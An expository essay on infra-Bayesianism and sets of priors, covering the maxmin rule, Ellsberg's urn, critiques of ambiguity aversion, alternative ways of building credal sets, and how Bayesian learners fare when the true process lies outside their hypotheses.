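# Where the set of priors comes from in infra-Bayesianism: non-realizability and partial hypotheses

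## Sets of priors, the maxmin rule and models that leave out the truth

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot hold a complete and correct model of their world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in a series of online posts in 2020. Like several older theories in economics and statistics, it replaces the single probability distribution of Bayesian decision theory with a set of distributions and ranks options by the worst expected result that the set allows. This worst-case rule does not specify which set an agent should use. Infra-Bayesianism's answer starts from the limits on what an agent can model.

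### From one prior to a set of them

A prior is the probability distribution an agent holds before seeing the evidence. Together with a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is, the prior determines which option the agent chooses. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility it would get in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adds up the products. This sum is the option's expected utility, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

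This procedure needs a probability for everything that bears on the choice, and there often seems to be no good reason to choose any particular number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the belief that global mean temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems right, it is hard to say why 0.7497 would be wrong. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases where an agent has no probabilities to assign, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. A fair coin toss involves only risk, because the probability of each outcome is known.

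A credal set (the philosopher Isaac Levi's term) represents Knightian uncertainty with a closed convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, and convex means that it includes every weighted average of any two distributions in it. With only two states, a single number fixes a distribution, so a credal set is an interval, such as all probabilities of rain from 0.30 to 0.45. Requiring convexity doesn't change decisions based on the worst case, because expected utility under an average of two distributions lies between the expected utilities under the two, so adding the averages to a set never lowers its minimum expected utility.

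The maxmin rule is then to choose the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest:

$$\max_{f}\ \min_{p \in C}\ \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here f ranges over the available options, s over the states and p over the distributions in the credal set C, and u is the utility function. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the rule its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They showed that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of axioms chooses as if by this formula, for some C. They connected the rule to an idea of the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 thought worst-case reasoning sensible when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

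Suppose a farmer must choose one use for a whole field before the season starts. Rice has a utility of 10 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one, sorghum has a utility of 0 in a wet season and 6 in a dry one, and leasing the field to a neighbour has a utility of 3.5 in either. Let p be the probability of a wet season.

| Use of the field | Expected utility | Lowest value, p from 0.30 to 0.45 | Lowest value, p from 0.35 to 0.40 |
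|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10p | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Sorghum | 6(1 − p) | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Lease | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With the wider interval, the farmer takes the lease because it has the highest worst-case expected utility. No single prior would lead her to choose it, because rice has an expected utility of at least 3.75 if p is 0.375 or more, and sorghum does if p is 0.375 or less. For every p, one of the crops beats the lease in expectation, but she does not know which.

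With the narrower interval she plants sorghum. The objection to the maxmin rule is that it gives no reason to prefer one interval to the other. Two farmers with identical fields, forecasts and utilities can both follow the rule and still plant different crops because they started with different sets of priors. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, C is whatever set fits the agent's preferences, and it need not match what the agent has been told. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) point out in *Attitude toward imprecise information* that the agent's information motivates the model but is not part of it.

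Gajdos and colleagues address this by including the information in the model. The agent learns that the true distribution lies in some set P, then evaluates options by the worst case over a set C selected from P. In the most specific version of the model, the agent shrinks P towards its centre by a factor that reflects personal distaste for imprecision. A factor of one third turns the interval from 0.30 to 0.45 into the interval from 0.35 to 0.40, so the two farmers above could have the same information but different tastes. A factor of zero leaves only the prior 0.375, which makes the agent an ordinary Bayesian. This explains how the agent gets from P to C, but P itself is still given from outside the model, and Gajdos and colleagues note that they have no theory of how such information comes about.

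### Learners and the truths they leave out

An agent that learns by acting must supply its own set of priors. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that act, observe the result, and try to collect as much reward as they can over time. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) illustrates the field's vocabulary with a bird facing three levers, each of which sometimes releases seeds.

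An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after every history of actions and observations. In the simplest environment for the bird, the levers release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, whatever has happened before. The probabilities can also depend on the past. In another environment, a lever is certain to release seeds unless it was also the last lever pressed, in which case the probability is 0.5. A policy is a rule for picking the bird's next action after each history.

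The bird does not know its environment, so it starts with a hypothesis class, the collection of hypotheses it can consider. Suppose this class contains every environment in which each lever yields seeds at some fixed rate. A Bayesian bird puts a prior over the class and updates it according to whether seeds appear.

Regret measures how well this goes. It is the shortfall of a policy against the best policy for a given hypothesis. If the rates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, a bird that always presses the third lever falls short by 0.6 per press. A bird that tries all three and then settles on the first loses something at the beginning and nothing afterwards, so its average regret tends to zero, which is roughly what it means to have learned the environment. (Regret serves here as a yardstick for learning. There is a separate decision rule, due to Leonard Savage, that tells people to minimise their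 greatest regret, and Gilboa and Schmeidler are careful to keep it apart from maxmin.)

A problem is realizable when the true environment is one of the hypotheses in the class, and non-realizable otherwise. The bird's problem is realizable with fixed-rate levers, but not with the second kind of feeder. On that feeder, a bird that changes lever every time gets seeds every time, while a bird that stays put gets them about half the time. Under every hypothesis in the fixed-rate class, the bird can do no better than to find the best lever and stay on it, so no prior over those hypotheses gives it a reason to keep switching once it thinks it knows the rates.

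In the realizable case, the prior gives some positive weight to the true hypothesis (a "grain of truth"), and theorems show that the agent's predictions come to match what happens. Kosoy told the podcast host Daniel Filan in March 2021 that Bayesian reasoning has no general guarantee without a grain of truth. Some results still hold if the environment is ergodic, meaning it settles into a stable statistical pattern, but she considers this far too strong an assumption about the real world.

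In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa Kosoy argue that the truth is nearly always missing from an agent's hypotheses. A learning algorithm has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler to compute than the algorithm as a whole. But an agent in the open world faces an environment that contains the agent itself, and perhaps other agents more complex still. No hypothesis that the agent has the computing power to run will describe all of that exactly. A rough model may still work well in practice, but a guarantee that holds only when the model is exact does not cover it.

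### Stating what one can and leaving the rest open

For non-realizable problems, the standard approach in learning theory is to look for the best approximation to the truth within the hypothesis class. This approach has good results for forecasting, but Diffractor and Vanessa found few for agents whose actions change what they see, and they proposed a different goal. An agent that cannot learn the whole environment may still be able to learn some easily computed property of it, and to benefit from that property if it holds.

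Kosoy had already taken this approach to forecasting in *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017), which allowed the true distribution over infinite sequences of observations to be any distribution and represented each hypothesis as a closed convex set of distributions. In 2020 Appel set out to condense her scattered posts on incomplete models into one short write-up. The original mathematics did not work, Kosoy found a more general version, and after five months the project had grown into a long series, whose first posts appeared that August. By their own account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote the text. Kosoy told Filan that the sets themselves came from the existing theory of imprecise probability, though she had read little of it when she had the idea. She considered the link to reinforcement learning and a generalisation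 of the sets to be new.

If an agent simply updates every distribution in its set on new evidence, the worst-case plan it favours afterwards can conflict with the plan it favoured before. The generalisation in the 2020 posts removes this conflict by attaching two numbers to each distribution, so that the agent keeps track of how probable its present situation was at the outset and how much utility was at stake in the situations that did not arise. Credal sets are the simplest case of the resulting objects, and the basic idea needs only credal sets.

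That idea is the partial hypothesis, a hypothesis that constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Give the bird this one: whatever has happened before, the first lever releases seeds with probability at least one half. The corresponding set contains every environment in which that is so. In some of them the other levers always pay, in some they never do, and in some they follow a pattern that no computer could reproduce. The bird did not pick these environments out one by one, and it did not have to judge how wide an interval to allow for the second lever. The infra-Bayesian answer to the objection, put plainly, is that C consists of whatever remains possible once the agent has stated the regularities it is able to represent. (Since what an agent observes depends on what it does, it strictly needs a credal set for each policy, and Kosoy's term for that assignment is a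 law.)

The maxmin rule then works as before. Diffractor and Vanessa call the imagined opponent who picks the worst case Murphy. If the bird tries another lever, Murphy picks an environment where that lever is empty. The policy with the best guarantee is therefore to press the first lever forever, which yields seeds on at least half the presses on average. No fixed-rate hypothesis describes the feeder that rewards switching, but the partial hypothesis is true of it, so the guarantee holds there too. This guarantee is a minimum, and the agent may do better when the environment is not the worst case.

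Filan asked Kosoy why an agent couldn't spread probability over the members of the set and remain Bayesian. Kosoy replied that averaging distributions gives a single distribution, with a definite prediction about everything. The bird would then have an exact probability for the second lever after every history, so it would again hold a complete model, which it must be able to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent does use an ordinary prior, but over partial hypotheses. It can hold many of them, weight them by probability, and apply the worst case only within each. If the world lies inside one of the sets, the hope is that the agent will learn this and exploit it.

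The set therefore has an origin, which it lacked in the farmer's case. Part of the objection still holds, because the rule still reflects a taste for caution. An agent that takes the worst case over everything its hypothesis leaves open behaves like the most imprecision-averse agent that Gajdos and colleagues allow for, the one who does not shrink P at all. The choice of regularities matters as well. A second bird at the same feeder might have a different partial hypothesis, also true, that any lever other than the last one pressed releases seeds with probability at least 0.9. Under the maxmin rule, this bird switches levers every time and eats twice as much as the first. Both birds follow the same rule with sets that contain the truth, and they may have watched the same seeds fall, but they differ in which regularity each could express.

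For any credal set, we can ask what determines it and how the agent's behavior would change if the set were chosen differently. Seven cases are simple enough for both questions to have definite answers: an urn with unknown contents, a run of coin flips that fits no hypothesis, two players who must predict each other, a sequence in which every second bit is zero, a row of slot machines with uncertain odds, a hot stove, and a bet in which a predictor picks the question.

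## Ellsberg's urn: what the maxmin rule leaves open about the set

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that is still the standard example of Knightian uncertainty. Of its 90 balls, 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and each of four bets pays a dollar on certain colours.

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
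|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | $1 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $1 | $1 |
| Red or yellow | $1 | 0 | $1 |

Most people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black. Most also prefer the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Each time they pick the bet whose odds they know, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow.

No single prior produces both choices. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black must think red more probable than black. If she also prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow, then P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides makes black more probable than red, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't use the number of red balls, so the contradiction remains even if she doubts the experimenter's claim that there are 30.

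The choices violate the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms for expected utility. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some outcome, changing that amount equally for both cannot reverse a preference between them. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both paid a dollar on yellow instead, they would become the bets on red or yellow and on black or yellow.

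The maxmin rule allows the reversal. Let b be the probability of black, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − b, and let C contain every b from 0 to 2/3. The bet on red is worth 1/3 for every b, while the bet on black is worth b, which falls to 0 if the urn has no black balls. The bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3 for every b, while the bet on red or yellow is worth 1 − b, which falls to 1/3 if all 60 non-red balls are black. The agent therefore makes the usual choices. She evaluates the bet on black at b = 0 and the bet on red or yellow at b = 2/3, whereas a Bayesian must use the same b for every bet.

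### Three sets for one urn

Many other sets give the same choices. If C runs from b = l to b = u, the bet on black is worth l and the bet on red or yellow is worth 1 − u, so the usual choices follow whenever l < 1/3 < u. An observer can infer from these choices that 1/3 lies strictly inside the agent's interval, but not how wide the interval is.

We can learn more about the set from the prices an agent will pay for bets. Suppose that dollars measure utility. If she pays x for the bet on black, her expected gain is b − x. In the worst case this is l − x, so she will pay at most l.

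| Values of b in C | Most she pays for black | Most she pays for red or yellow | Usual choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 1/4 to 5/12 | 1/4 | 7/12 | Yes |
| 1/3 only | 1/3 | 2/3 | No, indifferent both times |

The three agents are in the same position as the two farmers, and one would pay nothing for a ticket that another would buy for 33 cents. The middle interval isn't a range of possible urns, since a quarter of 90 balls is 22.5. An agent who uses it is relying on a view about which mixtures are likely, and the experimenter has given no grounds for one.

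### What the axioms determine

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, published in 1989 after a 1986 working paper, concerns preferences between acts. An act assigns to each state a lottery with known odds, such as a coin toss for a dollar. This makes it possible to mix two acts by tossing a coin, after the ball is drawn, to decide which one pays.

Several of the axioms are familiar from ordinary expected utility theory. The agent can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive. If one act's result is at least as good as another's in every state, she likes that act at least as well. If she prefers f to g and g to h, then f mixed with a small enough share of h is still better than g, and h mixed with a small enough share of f is still worse than g. She strictly prefers at least one act to another (non-degeneracy).

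The theory departs from expected utility in how it treats mixtures of two acts with a third. Under the standard independence axiom, someone who prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f with any act h to the same mixture of g with h. The usual choices at the urn violate this axiom. Mixing the bets on red and on black half and half with a bet on yellow gives, in effect, half a ticket on red or yellow and half a ticket on black or yellow. The agent with the widest interval values these at 1/6 and 1/3, so her preference for red over black reverses. This happens because yellow hedges black but not red, since yellow gains whatever probability black loses.

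Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weakened the axiom to certainty independence, which applies only when h is constant, meaning a lottery with the same odds in every state. A constant act shifts the expectation under every prior in C by the same amount, so it cannot serve as a hedge. They also thought people would find the weaker axiom easier to accept, because a mixture with a constant is easier to picture.

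Under the remaining axiom, uncertainty aversion, an agent who is indifferent between two acts must like a mixture of them at least as well as either. With the widest interval, the bet on black and the bet on yellow are each worth nothing to her. If she hedges by letting a fair coin decide which bet she holds, her chance of winning is b/2 + (2/3 − b)/2, which is 1/3 for every b. A Bayesian also satisfies the axiom, but she is always indifferent between the mixture and the two acts. If the axiom were reversed, so that agents disliked such mixtures, the formula would take the best case over C instead of the worst.

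The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet the axioms other than non-degeneracy if and only if she follows the maxmin rule for some utility function and some non-empty closed convex set C. The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. C is unique if non-degeneracy also holds.

In the proof, the axioms imply that the value of an act behaves like a minimum of averages. Doubling all the utilities doubles the value, adding a constant to them adds the same constant to the value, and the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. For each act of positive value, Gilboa and Schmeidler use a separating hyperplane to find a probability distribution under which that act's expected utility equals its value and every other act's expected utility is at least its own value. C is the smallest closed convex set containing all these distributions.

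At the urn, uniqueness means that an observer can tell the agents apart. If each agent must choose between the bet on black and a lottery that pays a dollar with a known chance of 1/8, the agent whose interval starts at 0 takes the lottery, and the agent whose interval starts at 1/4 takes the bet. Whenever two sets differ, some act has a different worst case under each, and the agents will choose differently between that act and a lottery whose value lies between the two worst cases. Bets on events may not be enough, because, as Gilboa and Schmeidler point out, one set can be smaller than another and still have the same lowest probability for every event. The observer then needs acts with more than two payoffs.

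A full record of someone's choices would therefore determine her C. But every non-empty closed convex set generates preferences that meet the axioms. An agent who is certain that the urn holds exactly 60 black balls satisfies them, and so does an agent whose set doesn't reflect the announced 30 red balls. The axioms don't help an agent choose among these sets.

### The critics and the replies

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) stated the arbitrariness objection in a footnote to *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*: the maxmin model replaces a subjective prior with a subjective set of priors, and the choice of an updating rule adds further freedom. They argued that a theory with more free parameters will fit more behaviour, but does so by attributing differences between people to unexplained taste. *Economics and Philosophy* published a revised version of their critique, *The Ambiguity Aversion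 Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009), and several replies to it.

The objection doesn't show that a single prior is any better grounded. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) granted in *Rejoinder*, their answer to the replies, that the Bayesian method has no account of what makes beliefs reasonable or of how agents should form them. The maxmin rule does leave more to choice, though. At the urn, a Bayesian has to pick one number and a maxmin agent has to pick two. With many states the gap is much larger, because a finite list of numbers always fixes a prior, whereas a convex set can have any number of corners or a curved edge.

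Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain the usual choices as a habit misapplied. Outside the laboratory, people who offer bets often know more than the people who take them, or can influence the odds, so it is sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds. They argue that subjects who carry this habit over to an urn that nobody has rigged are making a mistake. In support, they cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy. Of the subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery, 96 percent were indifferent to ambiguity, and of those who could not, 95 percent were averse to it. This is good evidence that confusion about probabilities accompanies most aversion to ambiguity in the laboratory, but it doesn't settle whether someone who understands the calculation and is still cautious is making a mistake.

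Their explanation would also show where the set comes from. If a rival fills the urn after hearing which colour the agent has bet on, the interval from 0 to 2/3 is the range of proportions he can choose. But then the agent should ask what the rival wants and knows, as in game theory, and she may be able to rule out part of the range. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that a model based on taste leaves these questions out.

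Their most striking examples involve information. Suppose that the agent with the widest interval will bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", and that she may first learn, free of charge, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, only red and black remain, and after she updates every distribution in C, the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. She now prefers red, which has a worst case of 1/3, to black, which has a worst case of 0, although she preferred "black or yellow" before the news. If she foresees this switch, she knows that accepting the information will in effect leave her with the bet on "red or yellow", worth 1/3 to her now, while refusing it lets her keep the bet on "black or yellow", worth 2/3, so she would pay up to 33 cents not to be told.

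With the interval from 1/4 to 5/12, she would pay at most 1/12 of a dollar, about 8 cents, and nothing with the single prior. So the choice of set also determines how strange her behaviour will be.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, defended her. If she could bind herself in advance to the bet on black or yellow, she would have no reason to avoid the news, so she is paying for commitment. He wrote that any such theory can do at most two of three things: allow every attitude to ambiguity, have agents carry out the plans they made, and make their choices depend only on what may still happen. The infra-Bayesian update rule of 2020 gives up the third, since it keeps track of the utility at stake in situations that did not arise. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to rules of this sort, because they think a state the agent knows to be ruled out should not affect what she does next.

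Siniscalchi's defence does little to settle how wide the interval should be. He holds that if someone has reflected on her preferences and isn't ashamed of them, a theorist who objects is only expressing a preference of his own. By that standard, a person who still uses 1/4 to 5/12 after thinking it over is not open to criticism, and neither is one who uses 0 to 2/3.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, address arbitrariness more directly by turning the charge against the single prior. They imagine a university talk titled "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who has never met the words, and can't tell whether they refer to enzymes or to algebraic groups, must as a good Bayesian have a probability that all cydophines are abordites. Answering 72.3 percent is consistent, but they consider it irrational to choose such a number arbitrarily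 and then act as if one had reasons for it. They ask that beliefs at least not contradict the available data, and as a higher standard that people hold only beliefs that data and reasoning can justify. They admit that the maxmin rule also has a drawback, since it violates the sure-thing principle, and they conclude that some situations may have no perfectly rational choice.

Their higher standard applies to sets of priors as well as to single priors. For the urn, the interval from 0 to 2/3 meets this standard because it contains exactly the probabilities of black that the experimenter's description allows. The interval from 1/4 to 5/12 meets it only if the agent has further evidence. However, the agent with the justified set will pay nothing for a bet on black and will pay 33 cents to avoid free information. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agreed with the critics that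 aversion to ambiguity does not make the usual choices rational. He proposed that an agent should aim at robust choices instead, and accepted that such choices depend on context and will sometimes break the standard consistency conditions.

### Other ways to obtain the set

Researchers outside infra-Bayesianism have tried to tie C to something other than taste. In the model of Gajdos and colleagues, the agent gets C by shrinking a set P. The urn is the easiest case for this model because the experimenter's description fixes P as 0 to 2/3. An agent who doesn't shrink P at all has the widest interval in the table above, a factor of one quarter gives 1/4 to 5/12, and a factor of zero gives 1/3. If the experimenter adds that at least 15 balls are black and at least 15 are yellow, P becomes 1/6 to 1/2, and the model predicts that the agent whose factor is one quarter will pay 7/24 of a dollar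 for the bet on black, about 29 cents instead of 25. Only the factor is still a matter of taste, and observers can measure it and check whether it stays the same from urn to urn. However, a farmer wondering about the rain has no experimenter to specify P.

The statistician Peter Walley, in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, started from the agent's own partial judgements. The agent states the highest prices she would pay for certain gambles, or compares some events by probability, and says nothing about the rest. C is then the set of all distributions that satisfy every judgement she has made, and the lowest expectation of any other gamble over this set is what Walley called its natural extension:

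$$\underline{E}(f)=\min\{\,E_p(f)\;:\;E_p(g_i)\ge c_i\ \text{for every } i\,\}$$

Here g₁, g₂, … are the gambles she has judged, and c₁, c₂, … are the prices she has put on them. At least one distribution must satisfy all her prices. None does if she would pay 40 cents for a bet on black, 40 cents for one on yellow and 33 cents for one on red, because she would then pay $1.13 in total for a certain dollar.

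Suppose her only judgement about the urn is that red has probability 1/3. The natural extension then allows black any probability from 0 to 2/3. If she adds that neither black nor yellow is less than half as probable as the other, b must lie between 2/9 and 4/9 (20 to 40 black balls), and she will pay 22 cents for the bet on black. The method adds no assumption of its own, so the end points follow entirely from her judgements. But if she had said three fifths instead of half, the interval would have been 1/4 to 5/12, and it's hard to see what in the experimenter's description could favour one fraction over the other.

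Walley's method is the closest of these approaches to the infra-Bayesian one, because a partial hypothesis also admits everything compatible with a stated constraint. The main difference is that Walley's constraints are commitments to bet, while a partial hypothesis is a claim about what the agent will observe, so later evidence can count against it. One can still ask why the agent considers these constraints and not others. Walley was also content to leave some pairs of options unranked where the maxmin rule would rank them. His approach shares a weakness with any method that relies only on the agent's judgements, because an agent who can assert very little will have a set so wide that the worst case alone determines her choice.

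The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent avoided such wide sets by starting from a single model. Their concern was with policymakers who have a working model of the economy and suspect that it is slightly wrong. C contains the working model, called the benchmark, and every distribution within some distance of it. Relative entropy measures the distance. If the benchmark gives an event the probability q, the relative entropy of an alternative p is

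$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

D is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If p is the true distribution, D is the average amount by which one observation raises the log odds of p against q, so D is small when the two distributions are hard to tell apart with data.

The unknown urn in Ellsberg's other experiment is a simple example. It holds 100 balls, black or red in unknown proportion, and the benchmark here is a chance of 1/2 for black. For p = 0.4, the two terms of the relative entropy are 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.089 and 0.6 ln 1.2 ≈ 0.109, which sum to about 0.020. By symmetry, p = 0.6 has the same distance, so a radius of about 0.020 nats gives the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. For p = 0.3, the sum is 0.3 ln 0.6 + 0.7 ln 1.4 ≈ 0.082, so a radius of that size gives the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. A radius of ln 2, about 0.693, includes every possible urn.

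The agent who uses the smaller ball will pay 40 cents for a one-dollar bet on black, and the agent who uses the larger will pay 30. Few people have any intuition about nats, so Hansen and Sargent and their co-workers translated the radius into a detection-error probability. Suppose a statistician sees some draws from the urn, made with replacement. She knows that the chance of black is either the benchmark 0.5 or the worst case in the ball, and she picks whichever makes the data more probable. The detection-error probability is the average of her chance of picking the worst case when the benchmark is true and her chance of picking the benchmark when the worst case is true. It is 50 percent when the ball has shrunk to a point, and it falls as the ball grows.

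| Interval for black | Radius in nats | Detection error, 25 draws | Detection error, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.020 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.082 | 15% | 2% |

The modeller chooses an error rate and calculates the radius from it. At roughly 15 percent, she will use the wide interval if she has 25 draws and the narrow one if she has 100. She therefore becomes less cautious as the data grow, as one would hope. It is also easier to discuss whether to worry about models that a statistician would confuse with the benchmark one time in seven than whether to use a radius of 0.082 nats.

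But the modeller still chooses the error rate. With 100 draws and a 2 percent error rate, she is back at 0.3 to 0.7, and there is no statistical reason to prefer 15 percent to 2. She also chooses the benchmark, and setting it at 1/2 for an urn she knows nothing about is the sort of arbitrary prior that Gilboa and colleagues objected to. Relative entropy is infinite whenever p gives positive probability to something that q rules out, so however large she makes the radius, no distribution in the ball allows an event that her working model treats as impossible. The method therefore protects her only against small errors in the probabilities of events that her model already allows.

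Credal learning theory, which Michele Caprio and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses data to determine the width of the set. Ordinary learning theory assumes that the training examples and the later cases come from one distribution. But a hospital that adopts a diagnostic program may have different patients from the hospitals that supplied the training records. Caprio and colleagues suggest inferring a credal set from several datasets from different sources, and they derive limits on a trained model's error when the new distribution lies in that set.

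One simple way to build such a set is to estimate a distribution from each dataset and take all their weighted averages. Suppose the same person has filled three earlier urns, and long runs of draws put their shares of black at 0.25, 0.33 and 0.40. The interval for the next urn is then 0.25 to 0.40, and the agent will pay up to 25 cents for a bet on black. She doesn't have to choose a radius or a degree of caution, and if a fourth urn is 55 percent black, the interval widens to include it. Of these methods, this one comes closest to determining the set from observation alone, but the agent must still decide which urns are relevant to the next one. If she includes urns filled by other people, her interval may double in width, and if she keeps only the most recent urn, she is left with a single prior. She must also assume that the next urn's share of black will fall within the range she has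 seen, although the person filling it could choose a share outside that range.

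## A sequence of coin flips that no hypothesis describes

An agent that forecasts a single run of coin flips has no other urns to compare it with. It has only the earlier flips and whatever it assumed at the start. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses such sequences to show what happens to a Bayesian whose starting assumption is false. Her agent assumes that the flips are independent, that heads has the same unknown probability (the bias) on every flip, and that all biases from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. After h heads in N flips, its posterior density for a bias θ is proportional to θ^h(1 − θ)^(N−h), and the mean of that density is its forecast for the next flip:

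$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{h+1}{N+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. According to Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989), John Venn and John Maynard Keynes were among those who ridiculed it, but it works for the kind of coin the agent assumes. If the bias is 0.7, the share of heads tends to 0.7 by the strong law of large numbers, and so does the forecast.

Suppose instead that the flips strictly alternate, starting with heads. The agent's forecast for heads tends to 1/2, which Gelb considers a reasonable approximation, since no coin fits the sequence better. But the agent never learns the pattern. Its forecast for heads is exactly 1/2 before each head and slightly above 1/2 before each tail, so it never gives the side that comes up a probability above 1/2.

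Gelb's last sequence has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. When a run of 4^m heads ends, there have been 2·4^m − 1 flips, and the number of heads is 1 + 4 + … + 4^m = (4^(m+1) − 1)/3. The share of heads is therefore

$$\frac{h}{N}=\frac{4^{m+1}-1}{3\,(2\cdot 4^m-1)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{2}{3}$$

The next run adds 2·4^m tails, which brings the total to 4^(m+1) − 1 flips and the share of heads to exactly 1/3. The share swings between these two levels forever.

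| Run just ended | Flips so far | Heads so far | Share of heads | Forecast of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 0.677 | 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 64 heads |

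At the start of each run, the forecast favours the side that came up in the previous run, and it takes roughly a third of the new run to switch. More data make the agent more confident but not more accurate. After 1,023 flips, its posterior for the bias is centred on 1/3 with a standard deviation of 0.015. After the next 1,024 flips, all heads, the posterior is centred on 2/3 with a standard deviation of 0.010. Just before each run of tails, the agent would pay up to 66 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the next flip is heads, and it would lose every time.

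### What a Bayesian learns with and without the truth

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if the prior gives the truth positive probability, the agent's forecasts of the whole future come to match the true probabilities. Statisticians call this merging of opinions. A simple inequality explains much of it. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the agent gives any data at least w times the probability that the truth gives them. Suppose a forecaster loses log₂(1/q) bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability q. Then over any number of flips, the agent loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than a forecaster who knew the truth. For a weight of one in a million, that is about 20 bits. Because the limit doesn't grow with the number of flips, the agent can't keep making forecasts that are much worse than the true probabilities.

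If Gelb's agent gave the sequence of doubling runs a weight of just one in a million and the rest of its prior stayed as before, it would consider that sequence more likely than not after 19 flips. After 31 flips, the odds in favor of the sequence would be about 1,400 to 1. The agent goes wrong only because its prior gives this sequence zero weight.

(A uniform prior also gives zero weight to every exact bias, including the true one. Forecasts for an ordinary coin still converge because the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, which is the main condition in a line of theorems that began with Lorraine Schwartz.)

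An older result by Joseph Doob shows that, under broad conditions, a Bayesian gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which it would fail to learn. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, does not find this very reassuring. Laplace's agent is likewise certain that the share of heads will converge. It gives probability zero to the sequence of doubling runs, but its certainty does not protect it if that sequence occurs.

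Berk showed in 1966 that even when the truth has no weight, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses nearest to it in relative entropy, provided that the draws are independent and from one fixed distribution, and that the hypotheses meet rather strong restrictions. Suppose that a coin is fair and the agent considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.6. The relative entropies are 0.087 and 0.020 nats, so the odds in favour of 0.6 grow by a factor of about e^0.067 per flip, reaching roughly 800 to 1 after 100 flips. The agent becomes sure of 0.6 and stays wrong by 0.1. If its two candidates are 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth, it doesn't settle on either. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the agent drifts between near-certainty in 0.4 and near-certainty in 0.6.

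Shalizi extended this kind of result to data in which each observation can depend on all the earlier ones. In his example, ones come in blocks of even length, separated by blocks of zeros of any length. The agent's hypotheses are Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of previous symbols. None of them is exactly right, because telling whether a block of ones can end can require looking back to its beginning, which may be any number of symbols back. But chains with long enough memories approximate the process as closely as desired.

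Shalizi's theorems require the average log loss of each hypothesis to settle down as the data accumulate. It does when heads and tails strictly alternate, and a bias of 1/2 then has the lowest loss, at one bit per flip. When the runs double in length, only the fair coin's average loss settles down. A coin with bias 2/3, for example, has an average loss of about 0.92 bits per flip at the end of each long run of heads and 1.25 bits at the end of each long run of tails. Shalizi also found that when the true process is not among the hypotheses, conditions on the prior alone do not seem to be enough. The prior has to suit the process that generates the data, and an agent that doesn't know the process can't check this beforehand.

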